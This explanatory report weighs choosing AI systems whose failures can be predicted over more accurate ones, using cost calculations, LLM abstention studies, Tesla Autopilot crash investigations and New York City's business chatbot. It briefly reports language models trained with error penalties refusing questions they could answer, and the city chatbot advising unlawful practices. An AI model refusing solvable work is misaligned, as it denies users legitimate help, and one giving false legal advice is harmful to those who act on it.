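# Objections to trading AI accuracy for predictability of failures

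## The proposed trade and the four objections to it

Trading accuracy for predictability means choosing an AI system whose mistakes people can predict over one that makes fewer mistakes that people can't predict. Researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and Princeton have argued for versions of this choice since 2023, mainly for high-stakes uses.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), illustrates the choice with two self-driving cars. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. The other performs better across the full range of driving conditions, but its failures are random. A human can drive the first car after dark, while the owner of the second never knows when to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the first car is safer, even though it fails more often. In this report,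 the first car is the predictable system and the second is the accurate system.

They also give a question-answering example with numbers. The accurate system answers 66% of the questions correctly, and forecasts of which questions it will get right have a mean squared error of 0.132. The predictable system answers 50% correctly, but the forecasts' error is 0.029. If a user will accept at most 1%, 5% or 10% wrong answers among those they use, the predictable system is more useful at each limit because the user can keep more of its answers.

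### Measuring whether failures are predictable

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. A car that completes 66 out of 100 trips safely has an accuracy of 0.66. Predictability of failures is how well a predictor can tell in advance, task by task, whether the system will fail. The predictor is a person or program that estimates the system's chance of success on each task before anyone uses its answer. It could be a passenger who checks for fog before setting out, or a small program trained on a chatbot's past test results. Research papers usually call such a program an "assessor".

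When the estimated chance is too low, the user can hand the task over to a person or another system, though this has a downside. The car that signals its driver to take the wheel at dusk is an example of such a hand-over. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, and describes two situations that call for it: the case is ambiguous, or it is too unlike anything in the system's training data.

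An invented example with ten questions makes the remaining terms concrete. The predictor gives its estimates first, and the outcomes follow.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

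Suppose the user hands over every question with a chance of success below 0.5, which are questions 7 to 10. This catches three of the four failures. Question 5 is a missed failure because the predictor did not flag it, so its harm occurs. Question 8 is a false flag because the system would have answered it correctly.

Researchers grade predictors on three measures.

- **Calibration** is agreement between the stated chances and how often success follows. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine a coding assistant that flags bugs with 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocks every change flagged with more than 85% confidence would stall dozens of sound ones.
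- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the predictor rates a random success above a random failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the predictor ranks 21 of them correctly, which gives 0.875.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 followed by a success adds 0.01 to the sum, and the same prediction followed by a failure adds 0.81. The ten questions average 0.142.

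A predictor can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a system succeeds on 70% of tasks, a predictor that gives every task a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to hand over. AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the tasks, so a predictor whose percentages are all far too high can still score 1. The Brier score penalises both faults, but its scale shifts with the system's accuracy. A predictor that gives the average accuracy q for every task scores q(1 − q), which serves as a baseline for the two question-answering systems. The accurate system's Brier score of 0.132 is about two-fifths below its baseline of 0.224, and the predictable system's score of 0.029 is almost nine-tenths below its baseline of 0.25.

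These metrics don't measure how much useful work is left after the hand-overs, so Pacchiardi and colleagues use the accuracy-rejection curve. It plots accuracy on the remaining tasks against the share of tasks handed over, starting with those the predictor rates lowest. In the ten-question example, accuracy starts at 60% and reaches 75% once the user has handed over the two lowest-rated questions, 83% after four, and 100% after six. The curve does not rise at every step, because a false flag removes a right answer.

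A user can use the curve to find the share of tasks to keep at a chosen error limit. If at most 20% of the kept answers may be wrong, the user keeps six of the ten questions. If the limit is 10%, the user keeps only four. Two systems' curves can cross, so which system is better may depend on the error limit.

The curve also shows how much is lost in the trade. A system that gets half of its questions right can keep at most 0.5/0.9 of them, or 56%, under a 10% error limit, however good its predictor is. Choosing the predictable system in the question-answering example therefore means handing over at least 44% of the questions. With a perfect predictor, the accurate system could keep 73%.

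### What the advocates claim

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, makes a weaker and a stronger case for predictability. The weaker is that "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable". Its example is six self-driving systems, each with a performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and those of two more on both together. The failures of the last two follow no simple rule based on either feature. Since all six are equally good on average, a buyer gives up no average performance by avoiding those two.

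The stronger version is that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". Both wordings also appear in the preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but only the stronger one recommends a trade. A trade means giving up accuracy, so all else is not equal, and the weaker claim doesn't specify how much to give up.

Zhou and colleagues give a real example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for AI agents on navigation tasks. An entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict. They suggest that a plot of accuracy against predictability could show Juohmaru to be preferable. But neither entrant beats the other on both measures, so Juohmaru is preferable only to someone who has already decided how many points of accuracy a gain in predictability is worth.

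Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents that carry out tasks such as editing code or issuing refunds, come close to the stronger claim. They prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that "fails rarely but unpredictably", though their appendix qualifies this preference with "often". They attribute the principle to aviation and nuclear engineering. They also make a more modest argument about two agents with the same accuracy. If one fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other fails on a different set at every run, engineers can debug the first and put guardrails around its weak spots, but they cannot do this for the second.

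Zhou and colleagues rest their case on what people need predictability for:

- **Trust.** Passengers rarely understand the software that drives a car. They can still rely on it sensibly if the weather and the road tell them whether it will cope.
- **Liability.** The law asks whether a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk. After an accident on a foggy mountain trip, a court has to ask whether any diligent method could have anticipated it, and unpredictable failures make that hard to prove.
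- **Control.** A human at the wheel helps only with enough notice. Without it, the arrangement can make matters worse, by giving everyone a false sense of security.
- **Safety.** Operators can confine a system to conditions where the risk of harm stays below a threshold, but to do that they must be able to estimate the risk.

They add alignment, the fit between what a system does and what its user wants. For example, a passenger who has just eaten a heavy dinner may ask for the shortest way home but be better served by a detour that avoids the bends, so anyone predicting success has to consider the passenger as well as the road.

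They also note that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, a caveat that applies to every version of the claim. A predictor that gives such a system a zero chance of success on every task earns a perfect Brier score. Pacchiardi and colleagues built their benchmark with this in mind, since ranking systems by prediction quality alone would put an always-failing system at the top. The accuracy-rejection curve avoids the problem because, at any useful error limit, a user can keep none of that system's tasks. A system that never fails is also perfectly predictable, so it involves no trade between accuracy and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues concede this point to critics who think capability will make reliability redundant, but answer that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

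Simplicity also doesn't guarantee predictable failures. If a program sends every customer complaint to the same department, anyone can predict what it will do. But predicting when it will be wrong requires knowing where each complaint belongs, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

Predictability is also relative to whoever is predicting. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a chosen family, with a fixed budget, can reach:

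unpredictability = min over predictors p in the family of E[S(p, v)]

Here v is the outcome and S is a score such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. A richer family or a bigger budget can lower the result, so failures that look random today may follow a pattern that nobody has found. But the result can have a floor. If a system succeeds on every task with probability 0.7, whatever the task, the best possible predictor always predicts 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Much depends on whether the accurate system's failures follow an undiscovered pattern or are random in this way.

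### The objections

Two of the four objections concern whether the trade is a good one. The other two are that nobody will make it and that nobody needs to. The distinction matters because a trade can be good even if nobody makes it.

The severity objection is that foreseen failures still do harm. The predictable system fails more often, and no predictor catches every failure. Severity here means the ratio of the harm from one missed failure to the burden of one hand-over. When that ratio is a thousand, a handful of missed failures can outweigh all the benefit of foresight. Severity is separate from frequency. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents, each 80% accurate, one of which misfiles documents while the other permanently deletes them. One can settle part of this objection by calculating the severity at which the ranking of the two systems flips for given rates of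 missed failures and false flags. Settling the rest requires records of deployed systems whose operators already knew how they failed, to see whether that knowledge prevented the harm.

The rare-catastrophe objection is that predicting ordinary errors does little to help predict the failures that matter most. People and programs learn to predict a system's mistakes from mistakes they have seen, and a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand. The advocates acknowledge this problem. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Zhou and colleagues remark that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average. Rare-event statistics can show how much testing is needed for a given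 level of assurance. Whether common errors help predict catastrophic ones is a separate empirical question that depends on whether the two share causes.

The market objection is that users and firms will take the most capable system anyway, so a developer who gives up accuracy will lose customers to one who does not. Someone can raise this objection and still accept everything the advocates say about safety. Opinion surveys cannot decide whether it is right. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern, but they also observe that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that are not perfectly reliable. Better evidence would come from what buyers choose and pay for when both kinds of system are available, especially where no human checks the output before it takes effect.

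Finally, the better-predictor objection is that the trade is unnecessary. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves list three ways to enlarge the set of tasks on which a user can rely: build better predictors, train more predictable models, or develop the two together. An objector would choose the first and keep the accurate system. Benchmarks provide direct evidence on this objection because they measure how well predictors anticipate the strongest models' failures. Training experiments can show whether making a model more predictable reduces its accuracy at all. Testing how well people predict failures requires experiments with human participants.

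But a good benchmark score will not be enough. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, warns that a high AUROC can arise merely because some software issues are harder than others. It proposes also measuring AUROC across repeated runs of the same issue, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers, such as a retry, repairs the failure. That test has to allow the same number of attempts with and without the alarm, because a second try will sometimes succeed anyway.

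## Cost calculations: when severe failures defeat the trade

Foreseeing a failure helps only if the user can then do something better than letting it happen. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, can pay a radiologist to read any scan. How much accuracy the hospital should give up for advance notice of failures depends on what the radiologist costs, how much harm a wrong reading does, and how many wrong readings still go undetected. A simple calculation with these quantities shows when the severity objection holds.

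### The rule for handing over

Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition gave the standard rule for declining to answer. In the form stated by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a system should abstain when its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let c be the cost of a missed failure, h the cost of a hand-over and p the predicted chance of success. Relying on the system costs (1 − p)c on average, so the user should hand over the task when

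(1 − p)c > h, which is the same as p < 1 − h/c.

Severity is the ratio c/h. At a severity of 2, the user hands over every task with less than a 50% chance of success, the same cut-off as in the ten-question example. The cut-off rises to 90% at a severity of 10 and to 99% at a severity of 100.

Researchers who train language models write the same rule as a scoring scheme. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, a rational agent answers only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Compared with a hand-over, a right answer saves h and a wrong one loses an extra c − h, so λ equals c/h − 1. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a hand-over (c/h = 10), λ is 9 and both formulas give a cut-off of 90%.

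When failures are severe, the predictor must distinguish between tasks with very similar chances of success. At c = 100h, a task with a 98% chance of success has an expected cost of 2h and should go to a person, but at 99.5% the expected cost is 0.5h and the AI should do it. An error of one or two percentage points can therefore reverse the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

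### A thousand tasks

Suppose the accurate system fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks and nobody can tell which. If each failure costs c and having a person do a task costs h, using the system for everything costs 100c, and giving everything to people costs 1,000h. Giving everything to people is cheaper when c is more than 10h. This assumes, for now, that people always succeed.

The predictable system fails on 200 tasks. Its predictor flags 190 of those failures, along with 40 tasks that the system would have got right. That makes 230 hand-overs and ten missed failures, for a total of 10c + 230h.

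The predictable system's total cost is less than 100c when c is above about 2.6h, and less than 1,000h when c is below 77h, so it is the cheapest choice only between those limits. The table gives the totals at five severities and includes a weaker predictor, described below.

| Cost of one missed failure | Accurate system for everything | People for everything | Predictable system, first predictor | Predictable system, weaker predictor |
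|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h | 200h | 1,000h | 250h | 320h |
| 5h | 500h | 1,000h | 280h | 440h |
| 10h | 1,000h | 1,000h | 330h | 640h |
| 50h | 5,000h | 1,000h | 730h | 2,240h |
| 100h | 10,000h | 1,000h | 1,230h | 4,240h |

Below the lower limit, failures cost too little to justify 230 hand-overs. Above the upper limit, the ten missed failures cost more than paying people to do the other 770 tasks. The accurate system is even worse there, costing about eight times as much as the predictable one at c = 100h. In this example, severe failures are a reason to use neither system, which is not the conclusion most objectors want.

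The 770 unflagged tasks contain ten failures, or one in 77, so relying on the system for them makes sense only if a failure is less than 77 times as bad as a hand-over. If a failure were 1,000 times as bad, it would make sense only if at most one unflagged task in 1,000 failed.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that changing the costs can change which model ranks best, and that users often don't know enough to set the costs. Pacchiardi and colleagues left cost-based scores out of their benchmark because each application would need its own figures. If a buyer cannot give c an exact value, knowing whether it is nearer to 5h or 500h is often enough to choose a column.

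### Weaker predictors

It was generous to assume that the first predictor caught 95% of the failures and wrongly flagged only 5% of the successes, which gives an AUROC of 0.95 from the flags alone. If the predictor instead flags 160 failures and 80 successes, the cost becomes 40c + 240h, and the range of c for which the trade is worthwhile narrows to between 4h and 19h.

If a predictor flags 120 failures and 160 successes, the predictable system is never the cheapest option. Its total cost of 80c + 280h is lower than the accurate system's only when c exceeds 14h, but people are cheaper than it whenever c exceeds 9h. These flags have an AUROC of 0.7, about the same as the better baseline predictors that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested.

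AUROC alone does not determine whether the trade is worthwhile, however. A predictor that flags all 200 failures and 480 successes also scores 0.7. It hands over 680 tasks but misses no failures. The cost is 680h however severe a failure would be, so the predictable system has the lowest cost at every severity above 6.8. For severe failures, a predictor is useful if it can identify some tasks that are almost certainly safe, even if it sorts the rest poorly.

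It is hard to identify tasks on which a model rarely fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested baseline predictors on models up to GPT-4o and found that users could give the model almost no tasks once the error limit fell much below 5%. A 5% limit corresponds to a severity of 20. If no group of tasks has a failure rate below 5%, people should do all the work when severity is above 20.

Zhou and colleagues report a real predictor at the opposite setting. It screened data-formatting tasks for versions of the language model GPT-3 and rejected those with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. With those rates, the predictable system in the example would still have 108 missed failures, more than the accurate system's 100, and could never have the lower total cost. The cut-off suits a severity barely above 1, where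 the aim is to avoid paying for attempts that are almost certain to fail. Anyone using the predictor for dangerous work would have to raise the cut-off and accept many more false flags.

The example assumes that the accurate system has no failure predictor, which favours the predictable system throughout. Even a mediocre predictor would lower the accurate system's cost and narrow the range in which the predictable system has the lower cost.

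### When the fallback is poor

The calculations so far assume that every hand-over succeeds. If no hand-over is possible, losses are 200c with the predictable system and 100c with the accurate one, and being able to predict failures has no benefit. This happens when a car recognises a dangerous stretch of road only once it is already on it, and nobody is able to take over the driving. If the car can predict the problem before the trip, its owner can stay at home. Declining the task in this way is also a hand-over, with h equal to the value of the lost trip, so the objection applies only when the user can neither delegate the task nor drop it.

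Limited staff can produce the same result. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers situations where nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining, but staff can process rejected cases only so fast. Suppose the staff can take only 100 of the 1,000 tasks. Even if the predictor sends them 100 genuine failures, another 100 failures remain. The predictable system then costs 100c + 100h, which is always more than 100c.

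If people can take only 230 tasks, the accurate system's owner can no longer hand everything over to them. Handing over 230 tasks at random would catch about 23 failures and cost 77c + 230h. The predictable system costs 10c + 230h and is now cheaper than the accurate one at every severity above 2.6h. The upper limit of 77h no longer applies, because it depended on people being able to do all the work. At high severity, the remaining alternative is to leave tasks undone.

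Human error also raises the upper limit on c. If people fail on 1% of tasks, giving them everything costs 1,000h + 10c and the predictable system costs 230h + 12.3c, so the limit goes from 77h to about 335h. If they fail on more than 1.3% of tasks, there is no upper limit, because the system is then more reliable than they are on the tasks its predictor leaves unflagged.

But people may fail on the same tasks as the system. A driver who takes over in fog may see little better than the car does. Suppose people handle the 40 falsely flagged tasks correctly but fail on 47% of the 190 tasks the system would have failed. That adds about 90 failures and brings the total back to 100. The predictable system now causes as much harm as the accurate one, and its owner has also paid for 230 hand-overs.

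A second AI system can be a poor fallback because it may fail on the same questions as the first. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) studied small language models that pass hard questions to a larger one. The two models' errors are correlated, so a question that is hard for the small model is more likely to be hard for the large one. When the small model was allowed to decline a question outright, the abstention rate rose by 4.1% on average, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. In risky work, a question that is hard for the small model may need to go to a person or be left unanswered.

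Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that adding a predictor can lead people to confuse increased safety with absolute safety. Someone who used to glance over every answer may stop checking the 770 unflagged ones, and then nobody would catch the ten failures among them that the predictor missed.

### When the missed failures are the worst ones

The calculation used the same cost for every failure. Suppose instead that each of the predictable system's ten missed failures is 20 times as costly as an ordinary one. Its total becomes 200c + 230h, which is more than 100c at any severity. A smaller multiple is enough to support the objection. Once a missed failure costs about 7.7 times as much as one of the accurate system's failures, the predictable system is not the cheapest choice at any severity.

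Missed failures could plausibly be worse than average. People prepare for familiar failures, and a predictor learns from them too, so the failures it misses may also be those for which nobody has a procedure. But this is a guess about how failures are distributed, and the missed failures could just as well be trivial slips on easy tasks. The accurate system's 100 failures may not all be ordinary either. If ten of them are also 20 times as costly, that system costs 290c, and the predictable system is again cheaper when c is above about 2.6h.

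Chow's rule can account for unequal stakes when the user can see them in advance. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejection varies by task, and the cost of failure can vary too. The user then compares the expected harm on each task with the cost of handing it over. Suppose a file-management agent has a 5% chance of misfiling a document and a 0.5% chance of wrongly deleting an archive. If a misfiling does harm c and a wrong deletion does 20 times as much, the expected harm is 0.05c for the filing and 0.1c for the deletion. If c is 15 times the cost of handing over either task, the expected harm is 0.75 times that cost for the filing and 1.5 times for the deletion, so the user should hand over the deletion and let the agent do the filing.

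This helps with archives because a deletion is recognisable as one, but it doesn't help when a routine request has disastrous consequences that nobody foresees.

Average cost can also mislead when harm is irreversible. It treats ten losses of c as equivalent to one loss of 10c, which is reasonable for refunds but not when the larger loss would close the firm. Suppose each missed failure has a 1% chance of ending the whole operation. Over 1,000 tasks, the predictable system's ten missed failures give a 10% chance of ruin, compared with 63% for the accurate system's hundred. After 10,000 tasks, the predictable system's chance of ruin has also reached 63%, so if the operation is meant to run for years, better prediction mostly delays ruin.

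Some buyers will therefore want to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. One way is to total the cost of only the most expensive tasks. For the costliest 500 of the 1,000, the predictable system still costs 10c + 230h, but people cost only 500h, so the upper limit falls from 77h to 27h. For the costliest 50, the predictable system costs 10c + 40h and people cost 50h. People are then cheaper whenever a failure costs more than a hand-over, which leaves no range in which the predictable system is the cheapest option. The more weight a buyer puts on the worst cases, the stronger the severity objection becomes, but it again favours people rather than the accurate system.

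Another way is to cap the error rate, as users of the accuracy-rejection curve do. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may have different physical units, such as injuries and hours of staff time, which makes it hard to weigh one against the other. Setting a cap doesn't require that comparison. In the example, a 5% cap lets the first predictor's owner keep 770 tasks, while the accurate system's owner can't reliably keep any, because about 10% of any batch will fail.

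Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy: rank cases by expected risk and reject those above a threshold. Setting a cap therefore still implies a judgment about how much worse a failure is than a hand-over. Someone who refuses to rely on the AI for a group of tasks in which one in 77 fails is treating a failure as worse than 77 hand-overs.

### Who applies the rule

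The example assumes that someone sets the cut-off to match the severity. A language model that decides for itself when to abstain may not do this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as penalties for wrong answers rose, models kept answering when they should have abstained, and their average scores on hard exam questions became strongly negative. Telling the models to use their own confidence in the decision made almost no difference, but applying the optimal rule from outside the model improved the results.

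*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models largely ignore penalties stated in the prompt. Training with different penalties did produce models with different degrees of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. But models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adjust to any penalty. A firm that trains for a fixed penalty has to know beforehand how severe failures will be, or keep several models.

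Che and colleagues found that training with error penalties can also make models stop answering, within ten training steps, questions they could still solve. Once a model rarely answers, a common normalisation step turns every penalty into an effective penalty of 1. A developer who wanted the 99% cut-off for a severity of 100 would then get the 50% cut-off for a severity of 2. Che and colleagues instead make the model report its confidence on every question, reward both accuracy and honest reporting, and apply the cut-off only when the model is in use. The user can then change c without retraining the model.

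### The case for simply buying accuracy

Objectors can point out that accuracy also becomes more valuable as failures get more severe. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put dollar costs on mistakes, delays and abstentions. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length were more economical once a mistake cost more than one cent. At ten cents, a single large model often did better than a cascade of cheaper ones. They advise firms automating meaningful work to use the most powerful model available, since errors probably cost far more than running the model.

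They compare accuracy with running costs rather than with predictability, but their reasoning also applies to the 1,000 tasks. If the accurate system's failures fall from 100 to 12 while the predictable system stays the same, the window closes completely, because preventing a failure avoids both the harm and the hand-over. The trade therefore makes most sense while accurate systems still fail fairly often, and a buyer should repeat the calculation whenever a more accurate system comes out.

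### What else foresight allows

The advocates' best reply is that the example counts only one use of foresight. Even if nobody can take over a task, a warning can reduce the harm. A hospital that knows a monitor will be unreliable during a procedure can have extra staff in the room. Warnings alone would make the predictable system the better choice only if they reduced the harm from the 190 foreseen failures by more than 53%. That would be hard to achieve, but it's possible where most of the harm comes from surprise.

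A stronger reply is to restrict use, which Zhou and colleagues claim as the safety benefit of predictability. A firm can sell the daytime car for daytime driving only. This prevents the 190 foreseen failures but loses the value of the trips it rules out. The ten missed failures remain, so the failure rate within the permitted use must still be low enough given their severity.

Rabanser and colleagues count redesign as an advantage of failures that recur on the same tasks, and it may be worth more over time. Removing half of the 190 foreseen failures would leave the predictable system with 105 failures, most of them still flagged, compared with the accurate system's 100. This changes the trade, though, because the buyer may be giving up some of the accuracy only until later repairs restore it.

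Insurance is the weakest of these replies. An insurer needs to know how often failures happen and how much they cost, and it can easily price a steady rate of 100 independent failures in 1,000 tasks even if nobody can predict which tasks will fail. Task-by-task predictions would let it charge more for riskier tasks, but insurance is possible without them. A payout also shifts the financial loss without undoing an injury. Zhou and colleagues note that liability depends on foreseeable risk, so an operator who foresaw a failure and went ahead anyway may be in a worse legal position than one who didn't foresee it.

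### Where the objection holds

If competent people can do the work, the severity objection defeats the trade when the cost of a missed failure, measured in hand-overs to a person, exceeds the average number of unflagged tasks per missed failure. This threshold was 77 with the generous predictor and 19 with the weaker one, and a buyer can estimate it from test results. If a missed failure costs five or ten times as much as a hand-over, the objection fails unless the predictor is poor. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the objection succeeds against any predictor that misses more than one failure per thousand unflagged tasks, but it then supports giving the work to people.

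An objector who recommends the accurate system when failures are severe must also show that nobody can step in or decline the task, that the fallback fails on the same tasks, or that the missed failures are much worse than the accurate system's failures.

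## Records from deployed systems: harm from failures already known

The cost calculations assumed that someone acts on every warning. But the people responsible for a system sometimes know how it fails and leave it in use anyway, in which case being able to predict the failure does not prevent the harm. The best-documented case involves a car that could not recognise a truck crossing its path.

### Autopilot and crossing trucks

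On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a truck turned left across the highway. Autopilot did not brake, and the car hit the side of the truck's trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. Autopilot combines automatic steering within the lane with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver is supposed to supervise it constantly.

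The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the car to brake automatically for crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported automatic brakes designed for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016.

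The failure was therefore predictable from the type of road. Vehicles can cross a highway that has junctions and driveways, but not a limited-access highway, which they enter and leave only by ramps. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads", yet the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The software did adjust the car's maximum speed to the type of road. It held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit on an undivided road earlier in the trip, but would have allowed 90 mph on the highway where the crash happened.

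The driver was the fallback if Autopilot failed. The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. But in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB noted earlier research showing that people are poor at passively monitoring automation, so a driver who has had little to do for half an hour is an unreliable fallback.

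In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. It asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying the limits. In 2016 Tesla had shortened how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and added a temporary lock-out after three warnings, but it had not blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla was the only one of the six carmakers that did not reply, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and its chairwoman was still asking Tesla for a response four years later, as Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

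By then a similar accident had happened. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The five-mile stretch of road had about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It also listed two contributing failures that the NTSB's earlier recommendations had addressed: Tesla had not limited where the system could operate, and NHTSA had not developed a way to verify such limits.

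The Delray Beach driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the collision, according to *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), a Florida appeals ruling. At the speed he was driving, the hands-off warnings in Tesla's 2016 update took at least two minutes to appear, so they would have come too late. If Autopilot had been blocked on that road, the driver would at least have known he had to steer.

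The pattern recurred in July 2023, when a Tesla Model Y hit a turning truck in a fatal crash on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA found in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

### Regulators and courts

NHTSA closed its first investigation in January 2017 after finding no defect in Autopilot or the automatic brakes. It had found no incident in which these systems failed to perform as designed, and the industry had not designed such brakes for crossing traffic. By this reasoning, a failure that the manufacturer has already documented can count as normal operation.

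NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and identified 211 in which the front of the car struck something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency concluded that the mismatch between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

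In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve Autopilot's controls and warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the recall and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. In preliminary tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update.

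Courts have disagreed about how much Tesla should pay for failures it could foresee. The Delray Beach driver's estate sought punitive damages, and a trial judge allowed the claim, partly because Tesla knew of the risk from cross traffic and had not restricted the system. An appeals court reversed the decision in February 2025. Florida law requires negligence comparable to manslaughter for punitive damages, and the court found that Tesla had met industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers. Before first using automatic steering, the driver had to accept a message that it was for highways with "no cross-traffic". The message shows that Tesla foresaw the failure, but it also helped to protect the company from punitive damages. The parties settled confidentially in July 2025 (Sri, *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*).

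A month later, a federal jury in Miami found against Tesla in the Benavides case, which concerned a different kind of crash. In April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach accident, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. DW reported that the jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

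The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla blames the driver, who admitted responsibility. Tesla also claimed that a pre-trial agreement would greatly reduce the payment, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, while the appeal was pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

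These rulings give limited support to Zhou and colleagues' argument that predictable failures make liability easier to establish. Foreseeability mattered in both cases, but the one verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash and may still be overturned on appeal. The verdict came too late to influence what the company did between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes.

### New York's business chatbot

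New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. Two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024 and found that it gave unlawful advice. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

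Officials had considered this kind of failure. At a panel discussion, the commissioner for small business services mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the remark in a report on the city's decision to leave its own chatbot online. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor, called that decision "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

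Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning was a poor substitute for predicting failures, because it applied to every answer and so didn't help users identify the wrong ones. The city was also telling business owners not to rely on the chatbot for the advice they needed from it.

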